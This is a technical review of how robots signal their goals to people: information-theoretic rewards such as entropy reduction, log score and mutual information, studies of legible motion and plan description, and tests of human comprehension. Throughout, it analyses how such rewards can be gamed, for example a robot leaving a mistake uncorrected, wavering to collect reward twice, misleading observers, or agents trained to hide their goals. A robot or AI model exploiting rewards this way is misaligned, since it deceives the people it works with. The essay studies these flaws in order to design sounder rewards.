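Rewarding entropy reduction can penalize a robot for correcting a mistake. Someone who has watched the arm fetch the cup all morning may start out 90% sure that it will do so again. If the arm is now reaching for the bottle, a movement that lowers their confidence in the cup to 50% makes their belief more accurate but less certain, so the robot loses 0.53 bits of reward. Unless it can make this person more than 90% sure of the bottle, the robot earns more by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

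### Earning the same reward twice

In the last row of the table, the hand drifts right, returns to the middle and drifts right again. The observer ends up with the same belief as after a single drift. A reward based on divergence counts all three changes in belief, totaling 1.80 bits instead of 0.53, so the robot can get more reward by wavering than by being clear.

The log score changes by +0.85, −0.85 and +0.85 bits, so the robot's net reward is 0.85 bits. Such a sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last beliefs count. Entropy reduction telescopes too, so wavering does not raise the total reward, although false beliefs still can. The values cancel only if the robot loses reward when the measure falls. If a designer counted gains and ignored losses, the same wavering would earn 1.70 bits under the log score. The cancellation is also inexact if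 later rewards count for less than earlier ones, because an early gain then outweighs an equal loss later.

Rewarding low entropy itself, rather than a reduction in entropy, causes a different problem. Once the belief has settled, the robot can collect the reward at every step while standing still. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) describes this problem for a robot that has to find out how a jointed object moves. The belief there is the robot's own, not a person's, but the arithmetic is the same. The system therefore rewards the drop in entropy, which the robot can earn only once.

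### When the observer knows how the robot behaves

Entropy reduction is a better guide to the truth if the observer knows the robot's policy. Imagine a person who knows exactly how often the arm makes each movement for each goal, and who starts with the correct odds. Of all the occasions on which Bayes' rule takes this person from 50% to 90%, they will be right on nine in ten. Their average change in log score is then

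0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits,

which is exactly the entropy reduction. The robot cannot raise this average by misleading such an observer, because the observer would allow for the misleading movements. If the arm always swung left before fetching the bottle on the right, the observer would read a left swing as a sign of the bottle.

Averaged over all goals and actions, the expected entropy reduction is called the mutual information between the goal G and the action A:

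I(G; A) = H(G) − H(G | A)

H(G | A) is the average entropy that remains after the observer has seen the action. In the earlier example, the arm drifted right with probability 0.6 if it was going for the bottle and 0.2 if it was going for the cup. If the arm drifts right, the observer gives the bottle a 75% chance, and 0.81 bits of entropy remain. If it doesn't, they give the bottle a 33% chance, and 0.92 bits remain. The arm drifts right 40% of the time, so the average remaining entropy is 0.88 bits and the mutual information is 0.12 bits. Sometimes the arm drifts right on its way to the cup, which lowers the log score by one bit, but the average includes those cases.

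The argument fails for most robots because they plan with a fixed observer model. In the model, a wide swing to the right has a probability of 0.3 if the goal is the bottle and 0.03 if it is the cup, so the swing raises the modelled belief in the bottle from 50% to 91% and earns the robot 0.56 bits. If the arm makes this swing every time, whatever its goal, the robot still earns 0.56 bits per swing, but the mutual information between the swing and the goal is zero. A person who interpreted the swings as the model assumes would gain 0.86 bits of log score whenever the goal was the bottle and lose 2.46 whenever it was the cup, an average loss of 0.80 bits if both goals are equally common.

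The reward neither encourages nor prevents this behaviour. An arm going for the cup could earn just as much by swinging left, but if something on the left makes swinging that way slightly less favourable, the arm will swing right and mislead the observer.

Even when mutual information is calculated from the robot's actual policy, it does not show whether a newcomer could read the behaviour. An arm might head for the cup whenever its goal is the bottle, and for the bottle whenever its goal is the cup, changing direction at the last moment. The mutual information between its goal and its first movement would be 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely goals. People could infer the goal perfectly from that movement once they had learned the pattern, but until then they would confidently infer the wrong goal every time.

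Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result about people who pursue goals with a robot's assistance. If someone rewires a person's controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, the mutual information between goals and outcomes stays the same, although the person can no longer achieve anything they want. The paper also distinguishes two reasons why a goal may remain hidden. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may lead to outcomes that look the same. For a robot, the remedy depends on the reason. An engineer can fix identical behaviour by changing the robot's movements, but if the movements already differ and the observer cannot see the difference, the robot needs a better vantage point or an explicit signal.

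### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used mutual information to train simulated agents without any observer model. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals carries the reward. Another agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching Alice. Alice trains alone to maximise

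expected task reward + β × I

where I is the mutual information between Alice's goal and Alice's behaviour. If β is positive, Alice learns to reveal the goal, and if β is negative, Alice learns to hide it. The size of β sets how much this matters compared with the task.

Strouse and colleagues tried two versions of I. One uses Alice's actions, and the other uses only the states she visits. The state version suits a robot whose actions are the forces in its joints, since an observer sees only the resulting positions. However, the program must then count how often each state occurs under each goal.

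For the action-based version, the program averages Alice's behaviour over both goals. This average is the policy Alice would seem to follow to someone who did not know the goal. The bonus at each step is the divergence of Alice's actual policy from the average. If Alice always goes left for one goal and right for the other, the average is an even split and the bonus is 1 bit. If Alice goes up for both goals, the bonus is zero.

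The first test used a five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner. With a positive β, Alice's first move revealed the goal. With a negative β, Alice went straight up and turned only when the shortest route required it. Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it.

In the second test, each agent needed a key that fitted only one of two doors, but Alice could take a longer route to a master key that opened both. When trained to hide the goal, Alice learned to give up some reward for secrecy and took this detour about half the time. Bob reached the door first or tied in much less than half of the episodes against this version of Alice, compared with nearly every episode against the others.

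Mutual information is accurate for an ideal observer, and Bob is close to one because he trained for 200,000 steps with a partner whose policy never changed. A person meeting a robot for the first time has had no such training. The formula also allows Alice to invent a code. For example, moving up could signal the left-hand goal, as long as Alice did not also move up for the right-hand one. A person would probably find that move ambiguous, since both goals are at the top of the grid.

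Strouse and colleagues describe mutual information as an upper bound on what Bob can infer, because an observer with limited abilities may not decode all of it. This makes it more dependable for hiding information than for sharing it. If mutual information is zero, no observer can do better than chance from Alice's behaviour alone, but even when it is high, people may not understand the information her behaviour carries.

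Alice also earns the bonus at every step, even though the first move has already revealed the goal. This did no harm in the grid, because the bonus was at most 0.025 points per step and future rewards shrank by a fifth per step. Even endless signalling would have earned at most 0.125 points, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. With a larger β, Alice might earn more by signalling forever than by reaching the goal.

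### Entropy as a cost when carrying an object together

When two people carry a table past a pillar, it may not matter which side they choose, as long as they choose the same one. Neither side is correct in advance, so it is less of a problem that entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) studied this situation in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*. A person and a wheeled robot each held one end of a light stick and had to get it past an obstacle in the middle of the room without talking.

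The robot estimates the person's belief about which side of the obstacle the pair will pass on. It starts from how far the stick has moved around the obstacle and updates this with the current velocities of both partners. The model treats the partners' choices as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities. For example, suppose the evidence so far favors neither side, and the person then makes a movement that is three times as likely if the pair is going left. If the robot does the same, the odds become nine to one, which gives a 90% belief in going left and an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the robot instead pulls just as clearly to the right, the two movements cancel and the entropy stays at 1 bit.

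Agreeing with the person is therefore the easiest way to reduce entropy, but the formula does not prioritise the person's choice. If the person pulls left as before and the robot makes a movement that is nine times as likely for the right as for the left, the entropy still falls, to 0.81 bits. Joining the person on the left would reduce it much further, but the robot might still go right if another part of its objective favoured that.

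The robot's controller simulates 100 possible sequences of movements over the next 3.75 seconds, uses them to find a plan with a low penalty, carries out the plan's first action and starts again. The penalty rises with closeness to the obstacle, distance left to the destination and the entropy of the person's modelled belief at each step. The entropy penalty accumulates while that belief remains uncertain, so the robot benefits from reducing the uncertainty early.

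Twenty-four people carried the stick with the robot three times under each of three controllers. The controller with the entropy cost succeeded in 98.6% of its 72 trials, compared with 88.9% for an otherwise identical controller without it. Yang and Mavrogiannis give no significance test for this difference of seven trials. A planner that had learned typical paths from human demonstrations succeeded in 51.4% of its trials. People also rated the robot as more fluent to work with when it used the entropy cost (5.7 out of 7, against 4.6 without it) and as more competent (6.1 out of 9, against 5.2). Both differences were significant.

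Motion tracking suggests why. With the entropy cost, the pair moved aside earlier and took a wider path. With the other controllers, the robot often drove straight at the obstacle and then tried to pass it on the opposite side from the person. Early commitment clearly helped, but the study does not show that it worked by changing what people believed. Nobody asked participants which side they expected to take, and someone holding a stick that is moving left may just follow it. Several participants said they were unsure how to communicate with the robot and whether it noticed them.

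### Rewarding changes to an operator's map

A reward based on how much a belief changes has the same weaknesses as the divergence. It counts false changes as gains, and it can reward the same belief more than once. *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward in a system called IG-MCTS (Information Gain Monte Carlo Tree Search). Its robot explores a simulated maze with a remote human operator. The operator has a map of the whole maze, but parts of it are wrong. The robot sees the cells around it accurately. At each step, it can either move or send the operator a picture from one of eight camera angles, and the operator can suggest a route. The reward is based on beliefs about the maze, but it could take the same form for beliefs about the robot's intention.

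The robot chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (R_task + ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖₁)

where x_t is the operator's map at time t. The expression between the double bars counts the cells that change between one map and the next. The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count for slightly less.

The observer model is a neural network that predicts how the operator will edit the map. To train the network, Chen and colleagues recruited more than 50 people online, each of whom corrected the maps of three mazes as a robot moved around and sent pictures. The network takes as input the current map, the robot's recent path and the cells visible in the picture. For every cell, it outputs the probability that the operator will add a wall and the probability that they will remove one. The expected information reward is the sum of these probabilities. If the network predicts changes to three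 cells with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected reward for the picture is 1.2.

The planner, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many possible futures and stores them as a branching tree. It runs more simulations on branches that have done well so far, but still tries those it has explored less. It then passes the results back up the tree to the action that led to them. IG-MCTS runs 100 simulations per decision and gives each cell the robot has not seen a 50% chance of being a wall.

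The task reward gives the robot a bonus for reaching each target and penalizes all other steps, with extra penalties for leaving the operator's suggested route or revisiting cells. To save computing time, a simulation ends as soon as the robot sends a picture. That would omit the penalties for later steps, so the planner subtracts 10 points for each picture, plus one point for each cell remaining on the route.

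The information reward does not distinguish corrections from mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a person misjudges the distance in a picture and marks a wall in the wrong cell, and the network correctly predicts this error. The prediction is impressive, but the reward counts the predicted error as information gain. If a picture makes the operator add a wall that does not exist, and a later picture makes them remove it, the robot receives two points even though the map is no better than before. A more accurate network would not solve this, since it would only predict the mistakes more reliably.

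The robot could instead earn reward for reducing the number of wrong cells on the map, gaining a point for each correction and losing one for each new mistake, so the total would telescope like the log score. The robot could calculate this reward for every cell it had seen itself.

The network's predictions are also far from exact. When Chen and colleagues compared the edits it predicted with the edits people made, the overlap was 0.352, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simple model based on distance reached 0.335, although its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about six times the network's.

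In the user study, ten graduate students wore eye trackers and guided the robot through two mazes with each of three methods. In teleoperation, they steered the robot with the keyboard. In instruction-following, the robot followed the route they suggested until something blocked it.

| | Teleoperation | Instruction-following | IG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent (MB) | 86.7 | 75.9 | 2.25 |
| Robot steps | 482 | 422 | 407 |
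| Map accuracy | 19% | 43% | 49% |
| Shifts of gaze per minute | 45.7 | 35.2 | 33.3 |

The IG-MCTS robot sent far less data than the others, but this is little evidence that the information reward works. It sent 12 or 13 pictures of 180 KB each, while the others sent one at every step. Any robot that sent pictures only occasionally would have reduced the data by a similar amount. A better comparison would have been a robot that sent a dozen pictures at random moments, to test whether the reward helped the IG-MCTS robot choose useful ones.

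Some of the robot's choices look useful. It often turned 45 degrees towards a corner so that one picture showed two walls. When an operator's route passed an opening that was missing from their map, the robot stopped to photograph it. The differences in map accuracy and number of steps were not statistically significant, and people steering by hand may have paid less attention to the map.

A later version, *IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May 2026, expands the study to 14 participants. It reports that the system sends over 97% less data than the alternatives and that eye tracking again indicates a lower mental workload than teleoperation. It describes the information reward as measuring how much the robot's actions "refine" the operator's perception, but the formula still counts every change, and the paper reports no figures for map accuracy. The larger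 study therefore strengthens the case that the system sends less data and reduces mental workload, but it does not show that operators end up with better maps.

### Using the log score to choose what to say

A robot that knows its own plan can calculate the log score, because it knows which belief would be correct. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, use this score to decide which parts of a plan a robot should describe first. They define information gain as the fall in cross-entropy between the robot's actual plan and the plan the user is likely to have in mind. Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, but here it reduces to the negative log score because the robot is certain of its own plan. Maximising information gain therefore means raising the probability that the user gives to the true plan.

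A statement scores high if it fits the robot's plan better than it fits the alternatives. If four equally likely plans all begin in the central corridor, "I will navigate to the central corridor" fits all of them and scores 0. "I will exit from the bottom door" scores 2 bits if only the robot's actual plan ends there, because it raises that plan's probability from a quarter to 1.

A false statement earns a reward of minus infinity. In this model, the user assumes that the robot mentions only actions in its plan, so a false statement reduces the probability of the true plan to zero. If the user allowed for mistakes, the penalty would be finite but still large. For example, if a user initially thought the cup and the bottle were equally likely targets and expected the robot to name the wrong one 1% of the time, an arm that said "bottle" while reaching for the cup would lose 5.6 bits.

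Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten people who read a simulated warehouse robot's description of its plan, one action at a time. After each action, the participants chose among three possible goals or said they did not know. When the robot began with the most informative actions, 85% of the answers were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. Reaching the same accuracy took half the plan when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot described it in chronological order.

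The backwards description worked fairly well because plans tend to differ most at the end. The informative order usually began with the objects the robot would collect and the door it would leave by. The questions had correct answers, so the responses are direct evidence that people understood the robot's goal. However, participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next, and somebody standing in its way might find a chronological description more useful.

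The log score can also guide movement. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe a simulated agent that crosses tunnels containing patches of different colours and tries to walk on its own colour. They change the value Q that the agent gives to each action to

Q + α × log P(true policy | action, state)

where the probability comes from the observer model. Actions that would also suit an agent with a different favourite colour lose value, so the agent steers around the other colours. As α rose from 0 to 5, the agent's legibility, as calculated by the observer model, rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%.

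In both systems, the probability inside the logarithm is the robot's estimate of what the observer believes. For the warehouse descriptions, Persiani and Hellström assumed that users knew exactly how the robot made its plans. A visitor who did not know that the robot sometimes had to recharge might take "I will navigate to the central corridor" as a clue to its destination, when it was only going to the charging station.

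## Testing whether people understand, and rewarding the robot for it

A legibility score or an information reward predicts what a person will understand. Researchers check these predictions with comprehension tests, which are questions or tasks whose correct answer depends on what the robot intends. They can mark an answer at once if the robot's software stores its goal; otherwise they have to wait and compare the answer with what the robot does. People's responses can also replace the observer model as the source of the communication reward, but people are much slower and less consistent than a formula.

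### Stopping the robot and asking for its goal

The simplest test is to stop the robot, or a video of it, partway through a movement and ask an observer which goal it is heading for. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes a related method from research on how people operate machines, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers using it ask people at several points during a task what is going on. Asking at different points in a robot's movement shows how early its goal becomes clear to an observer. These questions interrupt the task, which is why Liu and colleagues asked them midway through a simulation but not while people were steering a real arm.

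Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, make this criticism of the early tests of legible motion by Dragan and her colleagues. The robot had only two possible goals, so a random answer was right half the time. If people who don't know the goal choose evenly among k options, and a share p of all answers is correct, the share of people who really know it is

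(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With a cup and a bottle on the table, 70% correct answers mean that only 40% of people knew the goal and the rest guessed. With four objects, the same score would mean that 60% knew it. Luck also matters more in small groups. If 20 people all guess between two objects, there is about a 6% chance that 14 or more will be right.

The correction fails if people favour one answer. Someone who always says "bottle" will score 80% if the arm fetches the bottle in 80% of the clips, however it moves. Researchers can avoid this by making every goal equally common. They can also let people answer that they don't know, as Persiani and Hellström did with their warehouse robot, though cautious people will choose that option more often than others do.

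### Timing the answer and asking how sure people are

Researchers can also let observers decide when to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa asked people to stop a video as soon as they knew the goal. The time to a correct answer measures how soon someone is sure enough to act, which matters to a person working alongside a robot. This time also depends on the observer's caution and reflexes, so each observer should see both movements being compared.

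A timed test has to discourage people from answering before they know. Suppose a participant loses one point per second, plus a penalty for a wrong answer, and the goal becomes obvious after 1.5 seconds. A participant who waits until then loses 1.5 points, while one who guesses between two objects at the start loses half the penalty on average. Waiting is therefore better only if the penalty is more than 3 points.

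A question about confidence takes only a few more seconds and separates people who know the goal from people who happen to be right. It is most useful when people answer with a probability, because researchers can then apply the log score to the person's real belief instead of a modelled one. The log score also gives people no reason to exaggerate. An observer who is 70% sure of the bottle can expect a score of −0.88 bits if they report 70%, but −1.35 bits if they report 95%, because wrong answers then lower the score much more. Researchers cannot calculate a log score from a confidence rating of 1 to 7, and a high rating alone does not show whether the person is right.

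### Testing whether people know what the robot values

Someone who correctly guesses that the arm is reaching for the bottle may still not know what it would do if there were a vase on the table. To test this broader understanding, researchers ask people to predict what the robot will do in situations they have not seen.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave such a test to 124 people who watched a computer-controlled player in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the player's decisions. Another saw bars that broke the player's expected future reward into types, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the player's actions and described in their own words how it made decisions. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better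 descriptions than the group that saw neither. Including a group without explanations also controls for guessing, because it shows how well people do from common sense and from watching the game. But it means recruiting more people, since a quarter of the participants see no explanation.

A person who knew the robot's reward function could in principle make all of these predictions. In many systems, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed, energy use and distance from people. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed four tests of whether people understand the reward function.

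| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes how the robot makes decisions | Overlap with the robot's features and their ranking |
| Feature sub-selection | Picks features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preference elicitation | Chooses the best of several paths | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Shows the path they think is best | Reward of that path relative to the best possible one |

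The overlap is the number of items that the person's answer and the robot's reward function have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the robot values speed most, then distance from people, then energy, which gives three pairwise rankings. A person who swaps the last two gets two of the three right. The two lists together contain four different rankings, so the score for ranking is 2/4, or 0.5.

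That score is about half the maximum, compared with an average of 0.4 for someone who put the three features in a random order. Dividing by the number of features in either list does stop people from gaining by selecting every feature. If the robot uses two features out of six, a person who selects all six scores only 0.33 for the selection. Free response leaves the least room for lucky guesses, because people have to think of the features themselves, but researchers then have to read and code every answer.

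The tests with paths ask whether people can apply what they know. Sanneman and Shah planned to choose the questions for preference elicitation by information gain, so that each answer would be as informative as possible. They originally scored the best demonstration by dividing the reward of the person's path by that of the best path, which works badly if rewards can be negative. The later study by Sanneman and colleagues therefore also takes the worst possible path into account:

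score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

If the best path earns 10 points, the worst −10 and the person's path 4, the new formula gives a score of 0.7, while the original gives 0.4. Neither formula corrects for guessing. If random paths earned 0 points on average, their average score under the new formula would be 0.5, so 0.7 would be much less impressive than it looks.

The 2021 paper only proposed an experiment. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features to work best for simple reward functions, and demonstrations of the robot's behaviour to work best for complicated ones. The results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) did not fit that expectation. Showing people the reward function directly was effective whether it had few features or many. The next best method was to combine features into fewer, broader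 ones. Adding features to the reward function lowered people's understanding and raised their mental workload. Giving people full or nearly full information also raised their workload.

Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), used an experiment with people to validate four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches a robot's. A statistical analysis of the scores found two separate components: knowing the features and their weights, and knowing the behaviour that follows from them. A person can know that a robot arm's reward function gives speed more weight than energy and still fail to predict which way the arm will go around a vase, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

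### How much detail people can use

The 2023 study by Sanneman and colleagues is directly relevant to information gain because it varied the number of bits in an explanation separately from how useful those bits were. In one of its two tasks, each square of a five-by-five grid carried a reward between −1 and 1, and the best route collected the most reward. Participants saw a coloured map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions, but not the individual rewards.

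A map with more regions carries more information about where a square is. The researchers called this complexity and measured it as mutual information. They measured usefulness by distortion, the average squared error of the best possible prediction of the reward from the map. If two squares with rewards of 0 and 1 share a colour, the best prediction for both is 0.5 and the distortion is 0.25. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others grouped them by row or column, so they could be just as complex but much less useful.

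Each of the 51 people in the grid survey saw one map for a grid whose rewards changed smoothly and one for a grid with random rewards. They then ranked features by importance, drew their best route and rated their workload. Understanding fell as distortion rose. The correlation between distortion and the ranking score was −0.97 in the smooth grid and −0.83 in the random one, where −1 would mean the score always fell as distortion rose. The correlations for the routes were −0.63 and −0.68, respectively. Workload rose with complexity, but when the researchers analysed the grids separately, the increase was significant in only one.

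A reward that counted every bit would therefore favour detailed maps even if they grouped the squares by column. These maps would be harder to read and would not help people choose better routes. In the second task, where 47 people collected coloured samples, lower distortion again went with better rankings but not with significantly better routes. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated pictures. A robot that displayed its reward function this way could teach people what it was rewarded for without helping them predict where it would go.

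These tests are also expensive. Participants in the grid survey took 19.5 minutes on average and earned $7. Each person assessed only two maps, so every assessment cost at least $3.50. The researchers discarded the data from six of the 51 participants, who had failed attention checks or left answers incomplete.

### Knowing what a robot intends and what it can do

A person might pass every test described so far and still not know whether the robot will succeed. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues collect measures of how well people understand a robot's proficiency. They define proficiency by how likely the robot is to accomplish a task and how fully it does so. Both are measured within a given time, across variations in the robot's surroundings, and against the standard the situation demands.

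Their running example is a robot that fetches bolts and screws for a person building gearboxes. If the person knows that the robot is looking for bolts, they understand its intention. To understand its proficiency, they also have to know how likely it is to bring the right bolts before they run out. The same distinction applies to the arm from the first section, which lifts bottles safely 95 times in 100 and cups only 60 times. An observer may name its target correctly on every reach, and so score full marks on a test of intention, but still think that it lifts both objects safely 80 times in 100. To find this mistake, researchers would have to ask how often the arm succeeds with each object and compare the answers with the true figures. Guessing matters less here because the answer is a number, but someone who always answered 80 would look well informed about any robot with a success rate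 near 80%.

Norton and colleagues also separate what the robot communicates from what the person understands. They sort measures of understanding into perception, comprehension and projection, which cover whether the person notices the information, grasps its meaning and can tell what will happen next. A person might notice a blinking light without knowing what it means. Their list includes questions as well as changes the person makes to their commands or to the robot's surroundings. If the builder moves the bin of bolts closer to a robot with a short reach, they have probably understood its limits.

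Behaviour of this kind shows understanding as people use it and doesn't interrupt the work, but it is harder to interpret than an answer to a question. The builder may have moved the bin to make room for a coffee cup, and a worker who steps back from an arm may be wary of it without knowing where it is going. An experimenter can solve this by designing a task in which each of the robot's goals requires a different response from the person, so that a lucky guess is no more likely than in a test with questions. Norton and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use these measures to improve its communication over time, but their paper presents a framework and doesn't report an experiment.

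### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers often ask people whether they understood the robot, which is much easier than testing them. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I could tell what the robot was going to do." According to Sanneman and colleagues, few existing measures of understanding, including rating scales for explanations, have been validated experimentally.

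People's ratings of a robot often don't match their performance with it. Campos and Adorno's participants found the agent more transparent but did not finish significantly faster, whereas Goyal and colleagues' pedestrians walked more smoothly around a robot that they did not rate as significantly easier to read. Neither study is conclusive, because speed and smooth walking depend on more than understanding. Liu and colleagues did test comprehension. When they doubled the weight on legibility, people found the robot much more intuitive, but nearly all answers had already been correct at the lower weight, so better comprehension cannot explain most of the rise in ratings.

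*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* found that when the reward function was complicated, combining its features into broader ones reduced people's workload and improved their opinion of the explanation. On tests of understanding, however, these summaries did no better than direct information about the reward. A robot that learned from people's ratings of its explanations could therefore learn to favor summaries because they are pleasant to read, even when a person needed the details.

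Ratings can still be useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares several kinds of explanation in a large study of people working with computer agents, and presents a questionnaire whose scores correlate with measures of how well the team works. Such a questionnaire may be good enough to compare two designs across many people. Using it as a reward is riskier, because a correlation found among ordinary explanations may not hold once a robot searches for whatever raises the rating. A test with a correct answer at least ties the reward to the robot's actual goal.

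### Learning from how quickly people respond

A robot can learn to move legibly without a formula for legibility if its reward depends on how a person responds. In *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (2015), Stulp, Grizou and colleagues tried this in two experiments. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017), Busch, Grizou and colleagues extended it to a study with thirty people.

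In the task, a humanoid robot reaches for one of several coloured buttons and presses it. The person must press a button of the same colour as soon as they are confident which one the robot is reaching for. The robot gets a higher reward when the pair finishes quickly and without mistakes, so it benefits from any movement that lets the person recognise the colour sooner, although the reward has no explicit term for legibility. In *Optimization techniques for an ergonomic human-robot interaction*, Busch (2018) describes this as penalising movements that people interpret late or wrongly.

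A simple cost of this kind would be

cost = t + c × e

where t is the time in seconds until the person presses a button, e is 1 if they press the wrong one and 0 otherwise, and c is the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 5, a correct press after 1.2 seconds costs 1.2 and a wrong press after 0.6 seconds costs 5.6. The penalty has to be large enough to make reckless guessing unprofitable, as in the timed test.

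Hoang Dinh and colleagues, who built on this work, explain how the robot can improve its movements from such costs:

1. A few adjustable numbers describe the path. A formula that works like a damped spring pulls the hand towards the goal, and the numbers add a push that bends the path along the way. The push fades to zero, so the hand always arrives.
2. The robot tries several slightly different versions of the numbers, one per movement, while the person responds.
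3. The computer works out the cost of each movement and shifts the numbers towards the versions that cost least.
4. The robot tries new variations around the updated numbers, and the process repeats until the path stops changing or a set number of rounds is over.

For example, the arm might reach for the bottle with a swing of 0, 4 or 8 centimetres to the right, and the person might respond correctly after 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0 seconds. If the computer gives the three swings weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the next round will vary around their weighted average, 6 centimetres. The method doesn't require an explanation of why wider swings work. The arm also can't keep signalling forever, as the simulated agents in the maze studies could, because every version of the path ends at the bottle.

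This comes close to what Dragan had in mind when she called a separate communication reward provisional. The robot communicates because that helps the pair finish the task, and it learns from people instead of from a model of how actions affect beliefs. This only works where understanding speeds up the task, and the robot can't learn from a passer-by who has nothing to press.

Response times can also fall because the person gets better at the task. After watching the same arm reach dozens of times, someone may recognise that it is reaching for the bottle from a twitch of the elbow that a newcomer would miss. The robot would then earn a high reward for a private code, like the one Alice could have invented in the simulated grid. The best check is to test the learned movement on new people. Busch and colleagues did this and found that behaviour optimised for one person was also more legible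 to others. According to Hoang Dinh and colleagues, new people predicted better from the beginning, so the robot could need less time to adapt to them. How well the movement carried over also depended on how the robot represented it, which suggests that some representations leave more room for private codes than others.

What the robot learned transferred to new people but not to new tasks. A robot that has learned how to reach for one set of buttons may have to start again if someone rearranges them. Wallkötter and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of learning movements directly from people. A planner with an observer model can compute a new path for any layout, as long as the model is right. Hoang Dinh and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by generating movements for new tasks from those the robot had already learned. They also let the person reach into the robot's workspace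 during training, and the robot moved aside when a hand came near. Training penalized jerky motion as well as long response times.

### Putting an observer inside the learning loop

Reinforcement learning usually takes far more attempts than a person would sit through. Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, therefore used algorithms as observers. While the agent learns to reach a target, the observer estimates how likely the agent is to be heading there, and the agent receives this estimate as feedback.

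Their baseline was Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a value for each action in each state. After every step, it updates the value:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ discounts later rewards and α sets how fast the agent learns. An observer's feedback can be added to r. Suppose two routes to the bottle are equally short, so ordinary Q-learning gives them the same value. If an observer adds 0.1 to the reward for steps that point clearly to the bottle, and nothing for steps that suit the cup equally well, the clearer route gradually gets the higher value. Because the update includes the best next value, the agent will also learn to take an ambiguous step if it leads to a place where it can take clear ones.

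In five simulated environments, Bied and Chetouani compared three observers that estimated the agent's goal in different ways. The learned paths were significantly more legible than those of an agent without an observer. However, the researchers calculated legibility with a formula, and no people watched the agent. The experiments show that an agent can use an observer's feedback, but they could not test whether behavior learned from one person's feedback is legible to other people. Unlike a fixed algorithm, a human observer would also get tired, change their mind and occasionally look away.

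### Making the most of few answers

Busch's approach and Bied and Chetouani's differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. Bied and Chetouani use a simulated observer, which can judge a million steps with little computation. Busch uses button presses from people, which are real evidence of understanding, but a press arrives only once per movement and doesn't show which part of the movement revealed the goal. The robot has to find that out by varying the path and waiting for more presses.

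Each press is also noisy. If 70% of people can read one path and 75% can read another, it takes about 640 guesses per path before the difference is likely to be twice its standard error (the usual size of chance variation). At ten seconds per guess, comparing these two nearly equal paths takes three and a half hours of people's time. Large improvements are much easier to detect, so human feedback is best suited to the early stages of learning, when the robot's movements are still hard to read.

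One way to save effort is to train a model on people's responses and let the robot learn from the model. Wallkötter and colleagues describe a system by Zhao and colleagues in which a neural network learns to predict, from the first part of a movement, which goal an observer will expect. The system uses these predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The robot can practise as often as needed, and people only have to supply the original data. But the reward is again a modelled belief, with the same weaknesses as the formulas.

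What people are asked also matters. They can guess the robot's goal or say which of two movements was clearer. The second question is easy, but each answer yields little information. To compare the options, Wallkötter and colleagues gave their own method the share of observers choosing each goal, and gave another method, T-REX, only rankings of pairs of movements. Their method learned a better observer model from fewer examples. However, both methods learned from simulated observers, and real people might be more consistent in comparing movements than in guessing goals.

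A practical compromise would be to train the robot with a model of people's answers that takes little compute, and to use real answers to check the robot. The check should use new scenes and people whose answers were not used to train the model. Otherwise, a high score may reflect what participants had already learned about the robot.

### What the law requires

Manufacturers will soon have a legal reason to care about such tests. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, in the ergonomics part of Annex III, will require some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly and to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement.

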